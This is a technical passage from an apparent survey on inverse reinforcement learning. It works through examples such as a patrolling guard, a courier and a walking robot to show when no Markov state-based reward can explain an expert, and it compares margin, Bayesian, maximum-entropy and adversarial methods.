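- **An expert whom such a reward can explain.** Ng and Russell's program requires the expert to be exactly optimal. Abbeel and Ng allow a suboptimal expert but measure success by a reward of this form, and MMP pays for misfits through its slack.
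- **Stationary policies.** Each method computes only these, apart from the single random draw that starts an episode in Abbeel and Ng's mixture.

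## What one state-based reward cannot express

A guard who walks back and forth between two doors moves right through the middle of the corridor on one pass and left on the next. If the state is only the guard's position, no state-based reward makes this patrol better than every alternative. The proof depends only on the reward and the dynamics, not on the learning algorithm.

### Some stationary policy is always optimal

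Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any behaviour can achieve from state s, including behaviour that depends on the whole history. Future rewards and transitions depend only on s, so V*(s) is the same however the agent got there. It therefore satisfies

V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Now let π pick, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. This policy is stationary. Its own value satisfies the same equation with π's action in place of the maximum, and subtracting the two equations gives

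V*(s) − Vπ(s) = γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [ V*(s′) − Vπ(s′) ]

Let D be the largest value of V* − Vπ over all states. The right-hand side is at most γD, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1 and D is not negative, D must be zero, so π is optimal.

So an expert whose behaviour depends on history can equal the best stationary policy but never beat it. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that every policy, however it uses its history, has a stationary counterpart with the same expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. The expert's margin over that counterpart is therefore zero under any state-based reward. In a finite MDP, the counterpart takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits there, which is the formula Syed and colleagues applied to mixtures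 of policies. Laroche and colleagues knew of no earlier formal proof of the general result, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits one to Borkar in 1988.

The expert's policy and its stationary counterpart have the same value under every reward on states and actions, so the expert's margin over the counterpart is zero whatever weights a learner tries. If the expert's behaviour depends on history, the counterpart is a different policy, and the largest possible margin over all other policies is therefore zero.

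### A patrol that no reward on cells explains

Three cells A, M and B lie in a row, with a station to guard at each end. The actions are left, right and stay, and each always succeeds. The expert starts at A and repeats the cycle A, M, B, M forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and there is one feature per cell.

Suppose some reward on cells makes this patrol optimal. At A, the expert could stay but moves to M, so M must be worth at least as much as A. At M, the expert sometimes moves to A when it could stay, so A must be worth at least as much as M. The two cells therefore have equal value, and the same argument shows that B and M do too. Since all three cells have the same value v, the Bellman equation gives each the reward v − 0.9v = 0.1v. So the reward is constant, and under a constant reward every behaviour is optimal.

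The feature expectations show what a learner does with such a demonstration. The expert is at A at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, at M at every odd step, and at B at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on:

A: 1 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91

M: 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) = 4.74

B: 0.9² / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.36

Multiplied by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, these are about 0.291, 0.474 and 0.236.

Suppose Abbeel and Ng's loop starts with the policy of staying at A, which has feature expectations (10, 0, 0). The first weights are about (−0.80, 0.54, 0.27), and the best policy for them is to walk to M and stay there, which gives (1, 9, 0). The next weights are about (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82), and the best policy for them is to walk to B and stay there, which gives (1, 0.9, 8.1). With these three policies in the pool, the expert's lead falls to zero and the loop stops. Only weights that are equal across all three states achieve even a zero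 lead.

The second quadratic program then mixes the policies in the pool to match the expert. Under this mixture, the robot parks at A with probability 21.2 per cent, at M with 49.7 per cent and at B with 29.1 per cent. The match is exact. For example, the discounted time at B is 0.291 × 8.1 = 2.36, the same as the expert's. As guaranteed, the mixture is as good as the expert under every reward on cells, but the robot never patrols, because on every run it walks to one cell and stays there.

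Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes between using IRL to imitate an agent and using it to find out what the agent wants. A wrong reward does no harm in the first use if it helps the imitation, but the second use requires the right reward. For the patrol, both uses fail because the learned behaviour and the learned reward are both wrong.

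The other two classical methods also fail on this task. Ng and Russell's linear program requires one expert action for each cell, but the patrol has two at M. In maximum margin planning with the simplest loss, which counts the cells on a path that the teacher did not visit, every path in this corridor has a loss of zero. Zero weights then meet every required margin, and the method returns them because it penalizes large weights. A loss that compared paths step by step would require a positive margin, but no weights on cells could produce one.

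### Rewards on actions, and one bit of memory

Rewarding actions as well as cells helps only a little, though Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm handles such rewards without change. If the robot earns 1 for every step on which it changes cell, the reward isn't constant and the patrol is optimal, but so is shuttling between A and M forever.

That tie is unavoidable because an optimal policy takes only optimal actions. If the patrol is optimal, both left and right are optimal at M, so a robot that always turns left there does just as well and never visits B. The patrol's stationary counterpart turns right at M with probability 1/1.81, or about 55 per cent, and left otherwise. It keeps moving, but on roughly half its passes through M it returns to the station it has just left.

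One extra bit in the state breaks the tie. Let the bit record the last station the robot visited before the current time step, and set it to A at the start. The robot can now be in six states instead of three. Give a reward of 1 in the two states where it stands on the station that is due, which are "at B, last visited A" and "at A, last visited B", and 0 in the others. Under this reward the patrol earns 1 at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, for a value of

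0.9² + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.81/0.19 = 4.26

The stations are two steps apart, so no behaviour can collect these rewards sooner or more often, and any departure from the patrol delays at least one of them. The patrol is therefore the only optimal behaviour. It is also stationary now, because the robot at M goes right if it last visited A and left if it last visited B. The second-best deterministic stationary policy pauses for one step each time it returns to A and earns 3.58, which is 0.68 less than the patrol earns.

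The new reward also shows how far apart the three behaviours are that looked the same before:

| Behaviour | Discounted time at A, M, B | Value with the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 2.91, 4.74, 2.36 | 4.26 |
| Random turn at M | 2.91, 4.74, 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Park in a random cell | 2.91, 4.74, 2.36 | 0.24 |

A reward on states still can't single out the patrol if the bit the designer adds is the direction of the last move, which a real robot's state often already includes as its velocity. The patrol is also stationary in that state, since the robot at M keeps going. But from M, a step right leads to "at B, moved right" and a step left leads to "at A, moved left", wherever the robot came from. One of those two states would have to be worth more than the other on the way out and less on the way back. With this bit, the designer has to reward an action, such as carrying on through M without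 turning.

### Tasks that no reward expresses

The patrol is one case of a more general limit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a designer can convey to a reward-maximising agent. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. They define a task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every acceptable policy must have a higher value than every other policy. In the strict version, the acceptable ones must also tie with each other.
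- **An ordering over policies.** The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave the rest unranked.
- **An ordering over trajectories of a fixed length.** In their example, a run is good if the agent either arrives safely at the goal in under 30 steps or gets as far as a subgoal in under 20.

A reward expresses a task if the values it gives from the starting state (or, for trajectories, the discounted totals) meet the task's requirements. Abel and colleagues prove that for each type of task, some environment has a task of that type that no Markov reward expresses.

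Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The proof is short if the two states alternate whatever the agent does. Each value is then a sum of one part from the first state and one from the second, so

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

The two acceptable policies cannot both be better than the two unacceptable ones, because the two pairs have the same total value. The same equation shows how the two versions of acceptability differ. If the only unacceptable policy is the one that takes action 2 in both states, a reward that favours action 1 makes the other three policies better than that one. But no reward can do this and also make the three equal.

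A Markov reward scores each choice separately and adds up the scores, so it cannot express a preference about how two choices go together. In the patrol, the two choices happen in the same cell at different times, while in this example they happen in different states. Memory isn't the problem here, because every policy in this example is stationary. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A third looks more like a technicality, since it requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches.

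Such tasks are not especially rare. In small environments with four states and three actions, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, tasks that people care about may be easier or harder to express.

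The original theorem says that some environments have an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, overstate it as saying that every finite environment has one. An environment with a single state does not, because a policy there is just a choice of action, and a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set.

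#### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give a test. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", which contains every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute the discounted visits to each state and action for all the acceptable and fringe policies.
3. Look for a reward under which the acceptable policies tie and each beats every fringe policy by at least ε, and make ε as large as possible.
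4. If the largest ε is above zero, return the reward. Otherwise no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. If the optimal policy is acceptable, this sequence must pass through the fringe, so a policy further out is no better than some fringe policy.

Step 3 is a linear program close to Abbeel and Ng's margin problem, with visits to states and actions as the features. If the program contains every relevant rival and the visit counts are exact, a margin of zero proves that no reward of the assumed form makes the demonstrated behaviour strictly best. A margin close to zero gives a designer reason to doubt the state description before collecting more demonstrations.

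The test runs in polynomial time as long as the reward may take any real value. If the designer restricts it to a finite list of values, the version of the problem that Abel and colleagues studied becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The test also requires the environment's exact dynamics. It extends to several environments at once, but a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both.

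### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024) use a stricter standard in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They argue that the ranking of the other policies matters because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

Under the weaker standard, every deterministic stationary policy has a suitable reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives one that is +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. The patrol's failure is therefore more serious than a failure of ranking, because no reward meets even the weaker standard. The ±1 reward is not much use for transferring a goal, however, because it only encodes the policy. If a new obstacle appears in a corridor, the robot is still rewarded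 for walking into it.

Skalse and Abate look at three families of tasks.

A task may have several rewards, such as safety and speed, and a rule that ranks policies by their expected total for each. A single reward can reproduce that ranking only if it amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, it therefore cannot express a rule that puts safety strictly first, maximises whichever total is lowest, or maximises one total while keeping another above a threshold.

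When a rule concerns only expected discounted totals, the best policy need not depend on past rewards, because by Laroche and colleagues' theorem some stationary policy, possibly a random one, reaches the same totals. Skalse and Abate explain the result by suggesting that the policy may have to depend on past rewards, which isn't quite right for these rules. Such a rule also doesn't make the patrol the best policy. Suppose the aim is to maximise the smaller of the two stations' expected discounted times. The patrol scores 2.36, while a robot that chooses at random at the start, parking at A with probability 0.415 and at B otherwise, scores 4.74 even though it guards only one station on any given run.

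Most people are averse to risk and would take a certain $900,000 over a 50 per cent chance of $2,000,000. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function to the payoff. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a discounted total equal to such a function of another reward's discounted total. This is because, for these values of γ, any two rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. The proof considers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in a given environment. In some environments, a suitable reward does exist.

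When one state-based reward cannot express a task, the best policy can need memory. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose it maximises its average total minus a penalty on the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is above 2 per unit of variance, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it.

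Some instructions are about what the agent could do, for example "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise them. But if the instruction really depends on the environment, no single reward expresses it in all environments. This matters for IRL because the purpose of learning a reward is to use it in new environments. A reward learned in one building might correctly penalise the one-way doors there but not those in the next building.

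Skalse and Abate conclude that most reward-learning algorithms, which fit a single Markov reward, will often rest on a wrong model of the person they learn from. They leave open how much harm this does. A bound on the loss from using the best Markov approximation for a task that no Markov reward can express would be more useful to a practitioner than another example of such a task.

### What a richer state buys and what it costs

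All these results assume a fixed state description, usually one the designer chose. Abel and colleagues explicitly take the states as given. Bowling and colleagues instead start from a person's preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and ask when a reward can represent them.

Four of the five conditions set out by Bowling and colleagues are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which any preference must satisfy if it amounts to maximising expected utility. Roughly, the person can compare any two prospects, doesn't prefer in circles, ignores whatever two gambles have in common, and, given three ranked outcomes, would trade the middle one evenly for some gamble between the best and the worst. The fifth is "temporal γ-indifference". It says that adding the same first step to two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor between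 0 and 1 that depends on the step, but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward represents them, with a discount that may vary from step to step. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The patrol breaks the fifth axiom. At M, the guard prefers to go to B after arriving from A, but prefers to go to A after arriving from B. The two possible futures are the same in both cases, yet the preceding step reverses the preference. If the guard's observation at M includes whether A was visited last, the futures are no longer the same in the two cases, and the conflict disappears.

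This repair always works in principle. Under the first four axioms alone, one can define the reward for each step as the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. That reward represents the preferences exactly, but Bowling and colleagues point out that it generally requires a complete memory of the past.

Often much less memory is enough. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) considers a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, where the objective is the long-run average reward. A car that stops once and then drives on for ever has the same average as one that never stops, so no memoryless reward prefers it, even without discounting. A counter with three values (no visits, one, more than one) solves the problem, and the paper proves that finite memory suffices for a broad class of tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language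 for statements such as "always" and "eventually". Reward machines supply such memory. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that with these machines, a reward that is not Markov over the environment's states becomes Markov over pairs of environment state and machine state. For a strictly periodic task, a clock in the state can provide the needed memory.

Using several reward numbers per step does not remove the need for memory. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) characterise preferences that need a list of rewards in order of priority, but they assume that preferences are memoryless, and the guard's preferences depend on memory. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen ways to state a goal and rate many of them, including average rewards, constraints and priorities, as more expressive than a Markov reward. In their table, only temporal logic and goals written as programs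 can also express time.

The number of states grows quickly if the designer doesn't know what the state should record. In the patrol, adding one bit of memory doubles the number of states from three to six. With one feature per state and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations increases by a factor of about 2.3. Recording the whole history instead gives about 39 million possible paths after 20 steps, and almost none of them would appear in the demonstrations.

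A very rich state also makes the learned reward less informative. If the state contains the entire history, every deterministic behaviour is stationary, and the ±1 reward makes any of them uniquely optimal. The learner can then always find a reward that explains the expert perfectly, but that reward may only record what the expert did. The single bit in the patrol is useful because it leaves most behaviours unexplained. It also carries over to a longer corridor, where a robot rewarded for reaching the station that is due can work out a new route, provided that the learner has been told to remember the last station visited.

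## Whether other learning objectives remove the limit

A maximum-margin method assumes that the expert clearly outperforms every alternative under a single reward that holds for the whole task. Either part of this assumption can fail without the other. A commuter with fixed preferences may sometimes take the worse road, and so fail to outperform every alternative. A guard who patrols between two doors may never make a mistake, yet no single reward on positions explains the patrol. Most later methods no longer require the expert to clearly outperform every alternative, but they still assume a single reward.

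Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximum margin planning (MMP) has drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than any alternative. They say this happens quite often, because the demonstrator is imperfect or the planner's states capture only part of the situation. They therefore treat departures from the best plan as random. This assumption suits an imperfect demonstrator better than one who remembers something the planner's states leave out.

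Suppose the commuter takes the river road on seven days out of ten and the hill road on the other three. Let d be the river road's reward minus the hill road's. If d is positive, always taking the river road beats the commuter, and if d is negative, always taking the hill road does. So the commuter never has a positive margin. MMP gets round this with its slack. If the wrong road counts as a loss of 1, the average shortfall is

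0.7 · max(0, 1 − d) + 0.3 · max(0, 1 + d)

which is smallest at d = 1. But a commuter who took the river road every single day would also produce d = 1, given a slight penalty on large weights. MMP learns which road the commuter prefers and loses how often.

### A game against the weights

One way to cope with a poor expert is to try to beat them. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat learning as a game between a policy and a set of weights:

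v = max over π, min over w, of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ]

Abbeel and Ng's problem has the same form, but its weights can be positive or negative. Here the designer already knows which features are bad and flips their signs, so the weights are never negative. They also add up to 1. The learner picks a policy π, which may be randomized, and an opponent picks the weights w.

The value v is never negative, because the learner can always match the expert's feature expectations. If the expert is optimal under some allowed weights, the opponent can pick those weights and keep v at zero. If v is positive, the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are. The method can also run without an expert, and it then maximises the smallest feature total.

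Syed and Schapire solve the game with the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a standard method for repeated games. In each round, the algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights and then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did badly. They report that this is faster than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and easier to implement.

The game no longer needs an expert who is clearly best, but it still scores a policy by its feature totals alone.

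### Bayesian IRL

Instead of choosing one reward, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2007, derive a probability distribution over rewards. They start with a prior P(R), which records how plausible each reward is before any demonstration, and update it with every recorded action:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) · Πᵢ [ exp(αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(sᵢ, b)) ]

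Here Q*(s, a) is the value, under R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and α represents how reliable the expert is. In the three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 at the door, going right from the shelf is worth 8.1, and either of the other actions is worth 7.29. Under the model, the probability that the expert goes right is therefore 53 per cent if α is 1, and 97 per cent if α is 5. An occasional mistake by the expert makes a reward less probable but doesn't rule it out. The exact distribution is usually too hard to compute, so the method draws random samples from it.

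According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin solution is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. This prior falls off exponentially with the absolute size of each reward, so taking its logarithm gives the penalty λ Σ|r(s)| in Ng and Russell's program. The penalty therefore amounts to a prior assumption that most states have no reward.

The likelihood is a product over separate state-action pairs, so shuffling the pairs in a recording would not change the posterior.

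### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals. Many distributions over paths do so, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, which commits to nothing beyond the match. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

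subject to Σ P(ζ) = 1 and Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) its feature totals and f_E the expert's average totals. Give the first constraint a multiplier κ and the others a vector of multipliers w. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + κ + w·f(ζ) = 0

and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. A path with a higher reward is exponentially more likely, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely. For the commuter, the model gives d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and so reproduces the seven days out of ten.

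To fit the weights, the method repeatedly moves w in the direction

f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The maximum entropy update resembles MMP's, except that MMP compares the expert with the single path that scores highest once the margin is added, while maximum entropy compares the expert with an average over all paths. The algorithm computes this average without listing the paths. A backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of everything that can follow each action, which gives the action probabilities. A forward pass then uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.

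Maximum-entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL assign probabilities differently when routes fork. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that chooses action by action, as Bayesian IRL does, splits the probability evenly at A, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. This model gives different proportions for the return trip from B, even though the preferences are the same.

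#### The causal version

When actions have uncertain results, the 2008 method uses an approximation that partly treats chance outcomes as if the agent chose them. Suppose one action has a certain reward of 0 and another gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. The approximation weights each action by the average of its exponentiated rewards, which is 1 for the safe action and ½e² + ½e⁻² ≈ 3.76 for the gamble. The model therefore gives the gamble a probability of 79 per cent, although both actions have the same expected reward.

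Ziebart and two co-authors corrected this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices:

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The solution is a policy of the form

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

with Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)). Because the expectation over s′ is now outside the exponential, the agent picks the gamble half the time, as it should. The two versions coincide when actions have certain results.

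Rawat and Rust show that the causal model is nearly identical to dynamic discrete choice, a model that economists had used since the 1980s. The economists' agent always takes the best action rather than acting at random, but its reward includes a term that only the agent can see, not the researcher.

### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues compared the approaches on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked by GPS for 12 weeks. They cut the record into about 13,000 trips, wherever a cab had stopped for long enough, and discarded about 30 per cent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. A fifth of the rest served for training and the other 7,403 trips for testing. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which 22 features described by road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. Each model received a trip's start and destination and had to predict the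 route:

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest cost, action-by-action weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy was significantly better than every other model on each measure that applied. Rawat and Rust describe it as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but that figure is the share of distance matched, and only about half the routes matched almost completely. The model in the second-to-last row combines weights from a probabilistic model with an ordinary lowest-cost planner, as used in MMP, and closes 2.45 points of the 3.5-point gap between maximum margin and maximum entropy. Most of the gain in overlap therefore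 seems to come from learning the weights with a model that tolerates imperfect choices, and less from the way maximum entropy spreads probability over paths.

The study is good evidence against the maximum-margin objective on noisy data, but it hardly tests whether a single reward is enough. One set of weights covered all drivers and all trips. A cab driver's goal changes through the day, but the researchers had already split the data into trips and gave the models each destination. They also removed the most cyclic trips, and left to future work the features that would let the model represent a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour.

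### Why the order of events is lost

Imagine a courier who makes two trips from a depot every day, first to the pharmacy and then to the bank, returning to the depot after each. With one feature per place, the model has four possible days to consider: pharmacy then bank, bank then pharmacy, the pharmacy twice, or the bank twice. Write a and b for the rewards at the pharmacy and the bank. The maximum-entropy model gives the courier's actual day a probability of

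e^(a+b) / (e^(2a) + 2e^(a+b) + e^(2b)) = 1 / (2 + e^(a−b) + e^(b−a))

The probability of the courier's routine is never more than ¼, which it reaches when a and b are equal. So even after a thousand identical days, the best-fitting weights give the routine a one-in-four chance. Under these weights, the courier misses one of the two places on half of all days. Yet the model's feature totals match the courier's exactly, with an average of one visit to each place per day.

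Discounting barely helps. With γ = 0.9, earlier visits count for more, and the highest probability any weights can give the true routine rises to about 25.3 per cent. The same weights give two visits to the pharmacy a probability of about 30 per cent.

The limit applies to any stationary policy, whether or not it comes from the entropy formula. Such a policy leaves the depot for the pharmacy with some fixed probability p, so it produces the right day with probability p(1 − p), which is again at most 1/4. The same limit therefore applies to Bayesian IRL and the stationary causal model. With three places and three trips, the limit falls to 1/27.

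The courier follows a fixed order, but the fitted model treats it as a random choice between two equally likely options at the depot. A margin method gives some warning in such cases because it finds no positive margin. A maximum-entropy model always returns a proper distribution, and its matched features can be mistaken for success.

In the economists' version of the model, the random term stands for something the agent can see and the researcher cannot, such as the courier's memory of the first trip. But the standard model assumes that, given the observed state, these terms are independent from one step to the next. The courier's memory violates this assumption because it persists across steps, with the first trip determining the second. Rawat and Rust say that researchers make the assumption for computational convenience, and that methods which relax it are still burdensome.

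### Adversarial methods

Later methods replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator D to estimate the probability that a pair of state and action came from the expert. Rawat and Rust give its objective as

min over π, max over D, of E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π)

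GAIL trains a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and trains the learner's policy to make the two indistinguishable. Christiano reads Abbeel and Ng's weights as a classifier, and GAIL's discriminator is a far more flexible one. Since GAIL learns from samples, it needs neither hand-made features nor a model of the environment. It also doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

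For a given policy, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / ( d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a) )

where d_E and d_π are the discounted visits of the expert and the learner. If the courier keeps alternating between the two places for ever, some coin-tossing policy has exactly the same discounted visits. The discriminator is then ½ everywhere, and training has reached its goal. A larger network would make no difference, because it would still judge one pair of state and action at a time.

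The discriminator is also a poor reward to carry elsewhere, since the visits depend on the environment as well as on the expert's aims. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues in 2018, separates the two by building the discriminator from

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [ exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s) ]

The discounted h terms nearly cancel when summed along a path. Over an infinite path, only −h(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state. So h can absorb the effects of the training environment, and g is the reward to keep. If actions have deterministic results and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant.

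In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs. The policy trained with GAIL failed completely, while an agent trained on AIRL's reward learned a new crawling gait. AIRL's reward transferred better, but g still depends only on the current state and action. It could reward the ant for moving forward with four working legs or two, but it could not reward the courier for going to the bank second unless the state recorded the first trip.

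### Margins and feature matching in 2025 and 2026

Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey presents margin methods as a starting point whose trouble with noisy demonstrations motivated probabilistic methods. Feature matching has lasted better, as a constraint in maximum entropy methods and in GAIL, which extends it from feature totals to the full distribution of state-action visits.

Some recent work has returned to constraints like Ng and Russell's, because a noise model can be wrong too. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several demonstrators who are all imperfect. For each one, the user states a bound εₖ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best policy. The feasible set contains every reward that respects all the bounds. From this set, the method picks the reward r that maximises

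r·(d̄_E − d_base)

where d̄_E is the demonstrators' average visits and d_base those of a policy known to be much worse. This is a margin again, but over one weak rival instead of every alternative.

The researchers tested the feasible-set method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one portal and walked past the rest. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy for the learned reward, when both were scored by that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. Maximum entropy handles random mistakes well, but most of these demonstrators made the same mistake. The pooled recordings mostly showed them ignoring portals, and a likelihood model tends to assign high reward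 to frequent behavior.

The gap was similar with a small language model and five demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, against 32 per cent for maximum entropy. The main weakness is that somebody has to supply the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial when they are unknown.

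Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, come from a field that infers the objective of an optimisation problem from its solution. They work with costs instead of rewards and start from a rough guess ĉ at the true cost. Their method chooses the cost c that minimises

α‖c − ĉ‖² + [ expert's expected cost under c − lowest possible expected cost under c ]

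A large α favours the guess, and a small α favours the demonstrations. The paper relaxes the problem this way because it treats the exact version, which requires the expert to be optimal, as infeasible when the expert is suboptimal. Strictly, a constant cost satisfies even the exact version if the designer allows such a cost. A constant cost also reaches the relaxed problem's minimum of zero at α = 0, so only the guess keeps the method from returning this useless answer.

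Both lines of work have trouble scaling. Junca and Leiva note that learning a whole feasible set becomes impractical in large state spaces, and the bound on the number of iterations their own algorithm needs grows with the cube of the number of states when α is above zero.

Neither approach adds a reward for following the courier's order. Any reward that makes one trip from the depot better than the other makes the alternating courier suboptimal. Kim and colleagues' method then has to account for the shortfall with εₖ, and Junca and Leiva's with the second term of their objective. These methods cannot distinguish a courier who follows the right order every day from one who keeps making mistakes.

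## Periodic tasks and rewards tied to a clock

The courier's two daily trips form a short cycle, and a reward learned from feature totals can lose the structure of longer cycles in the same way. Suppose a four-legged robot walks by lifting one foot at a time, for one time step each, always in the order back-right, front-right, back-left, front-left. Each foot has one feature, which equals 1 while that foot is up.

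### What feature totals keep of a cycle

If a behaviour repeats exactly every L steps, each cycle adds the same features as the one before, shrunk by a further factor of γᴸ. The feature expectations are therefore

μ = [ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + … + γᴸ⁻¹φ(s_{L−1}) ] / (1 − γᴸ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ turns these totals into shares of time. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γᴸ) approaches 1/L, so the shares approach the plain average of each feature over one cycle. For the robot, each foot's share approaches 25 per cent.

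These averages would be the same if the robot reversed the order of its feet, held each foot up for five steps instead of one, or picked a foot at random at every step. Discounting makes them depend slightly on the order. With γ = 0.99, the shares are 25.4, 25.1, 24.9 and 24.6 per cent, from the first foot lifted to the last. But these differences depend on where the recording starts, and they average out if recordings start at random points in the cycle.

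Better features can recover some of the lost information. A feature that counts how often the front-right foot lifts straight after the back-right foot records part of the order in which the feet move. On a two-legged robot, each foot can spend the same amount of time on the ground in walking as in hopping, but a feature for "both feet in the air" distinguishes the two.

### When the state already shows the stage

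A cyclic task needs no clock if the current state always determines what the expert does next. For example, a swinging leg passes through the vertical going forward and going back, but its velocity is different each time. A state that contains the angles and velocities of all the joints is usually enough to identify the stage of a walk. Walking is then a stationary policy, and the proof that a history-dependent expert can't have a positive margin doesn't apply. The features still have to express the right preference. In the patrol, knowing the direction of travel helped only if the reward could also depend on the action.

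A timed pause is harder, as when a robot arm must hold still for exactly 30 time steps before each weld. The arm's angles and velocities don't change during the pause, so a stationary policy can only end the pause at random. If it does so with probability 1/30 at each step, the average pause is 30 steps, but 29 per cent of pauses last 10 steps or fewer and 13 per cent last more than 60.

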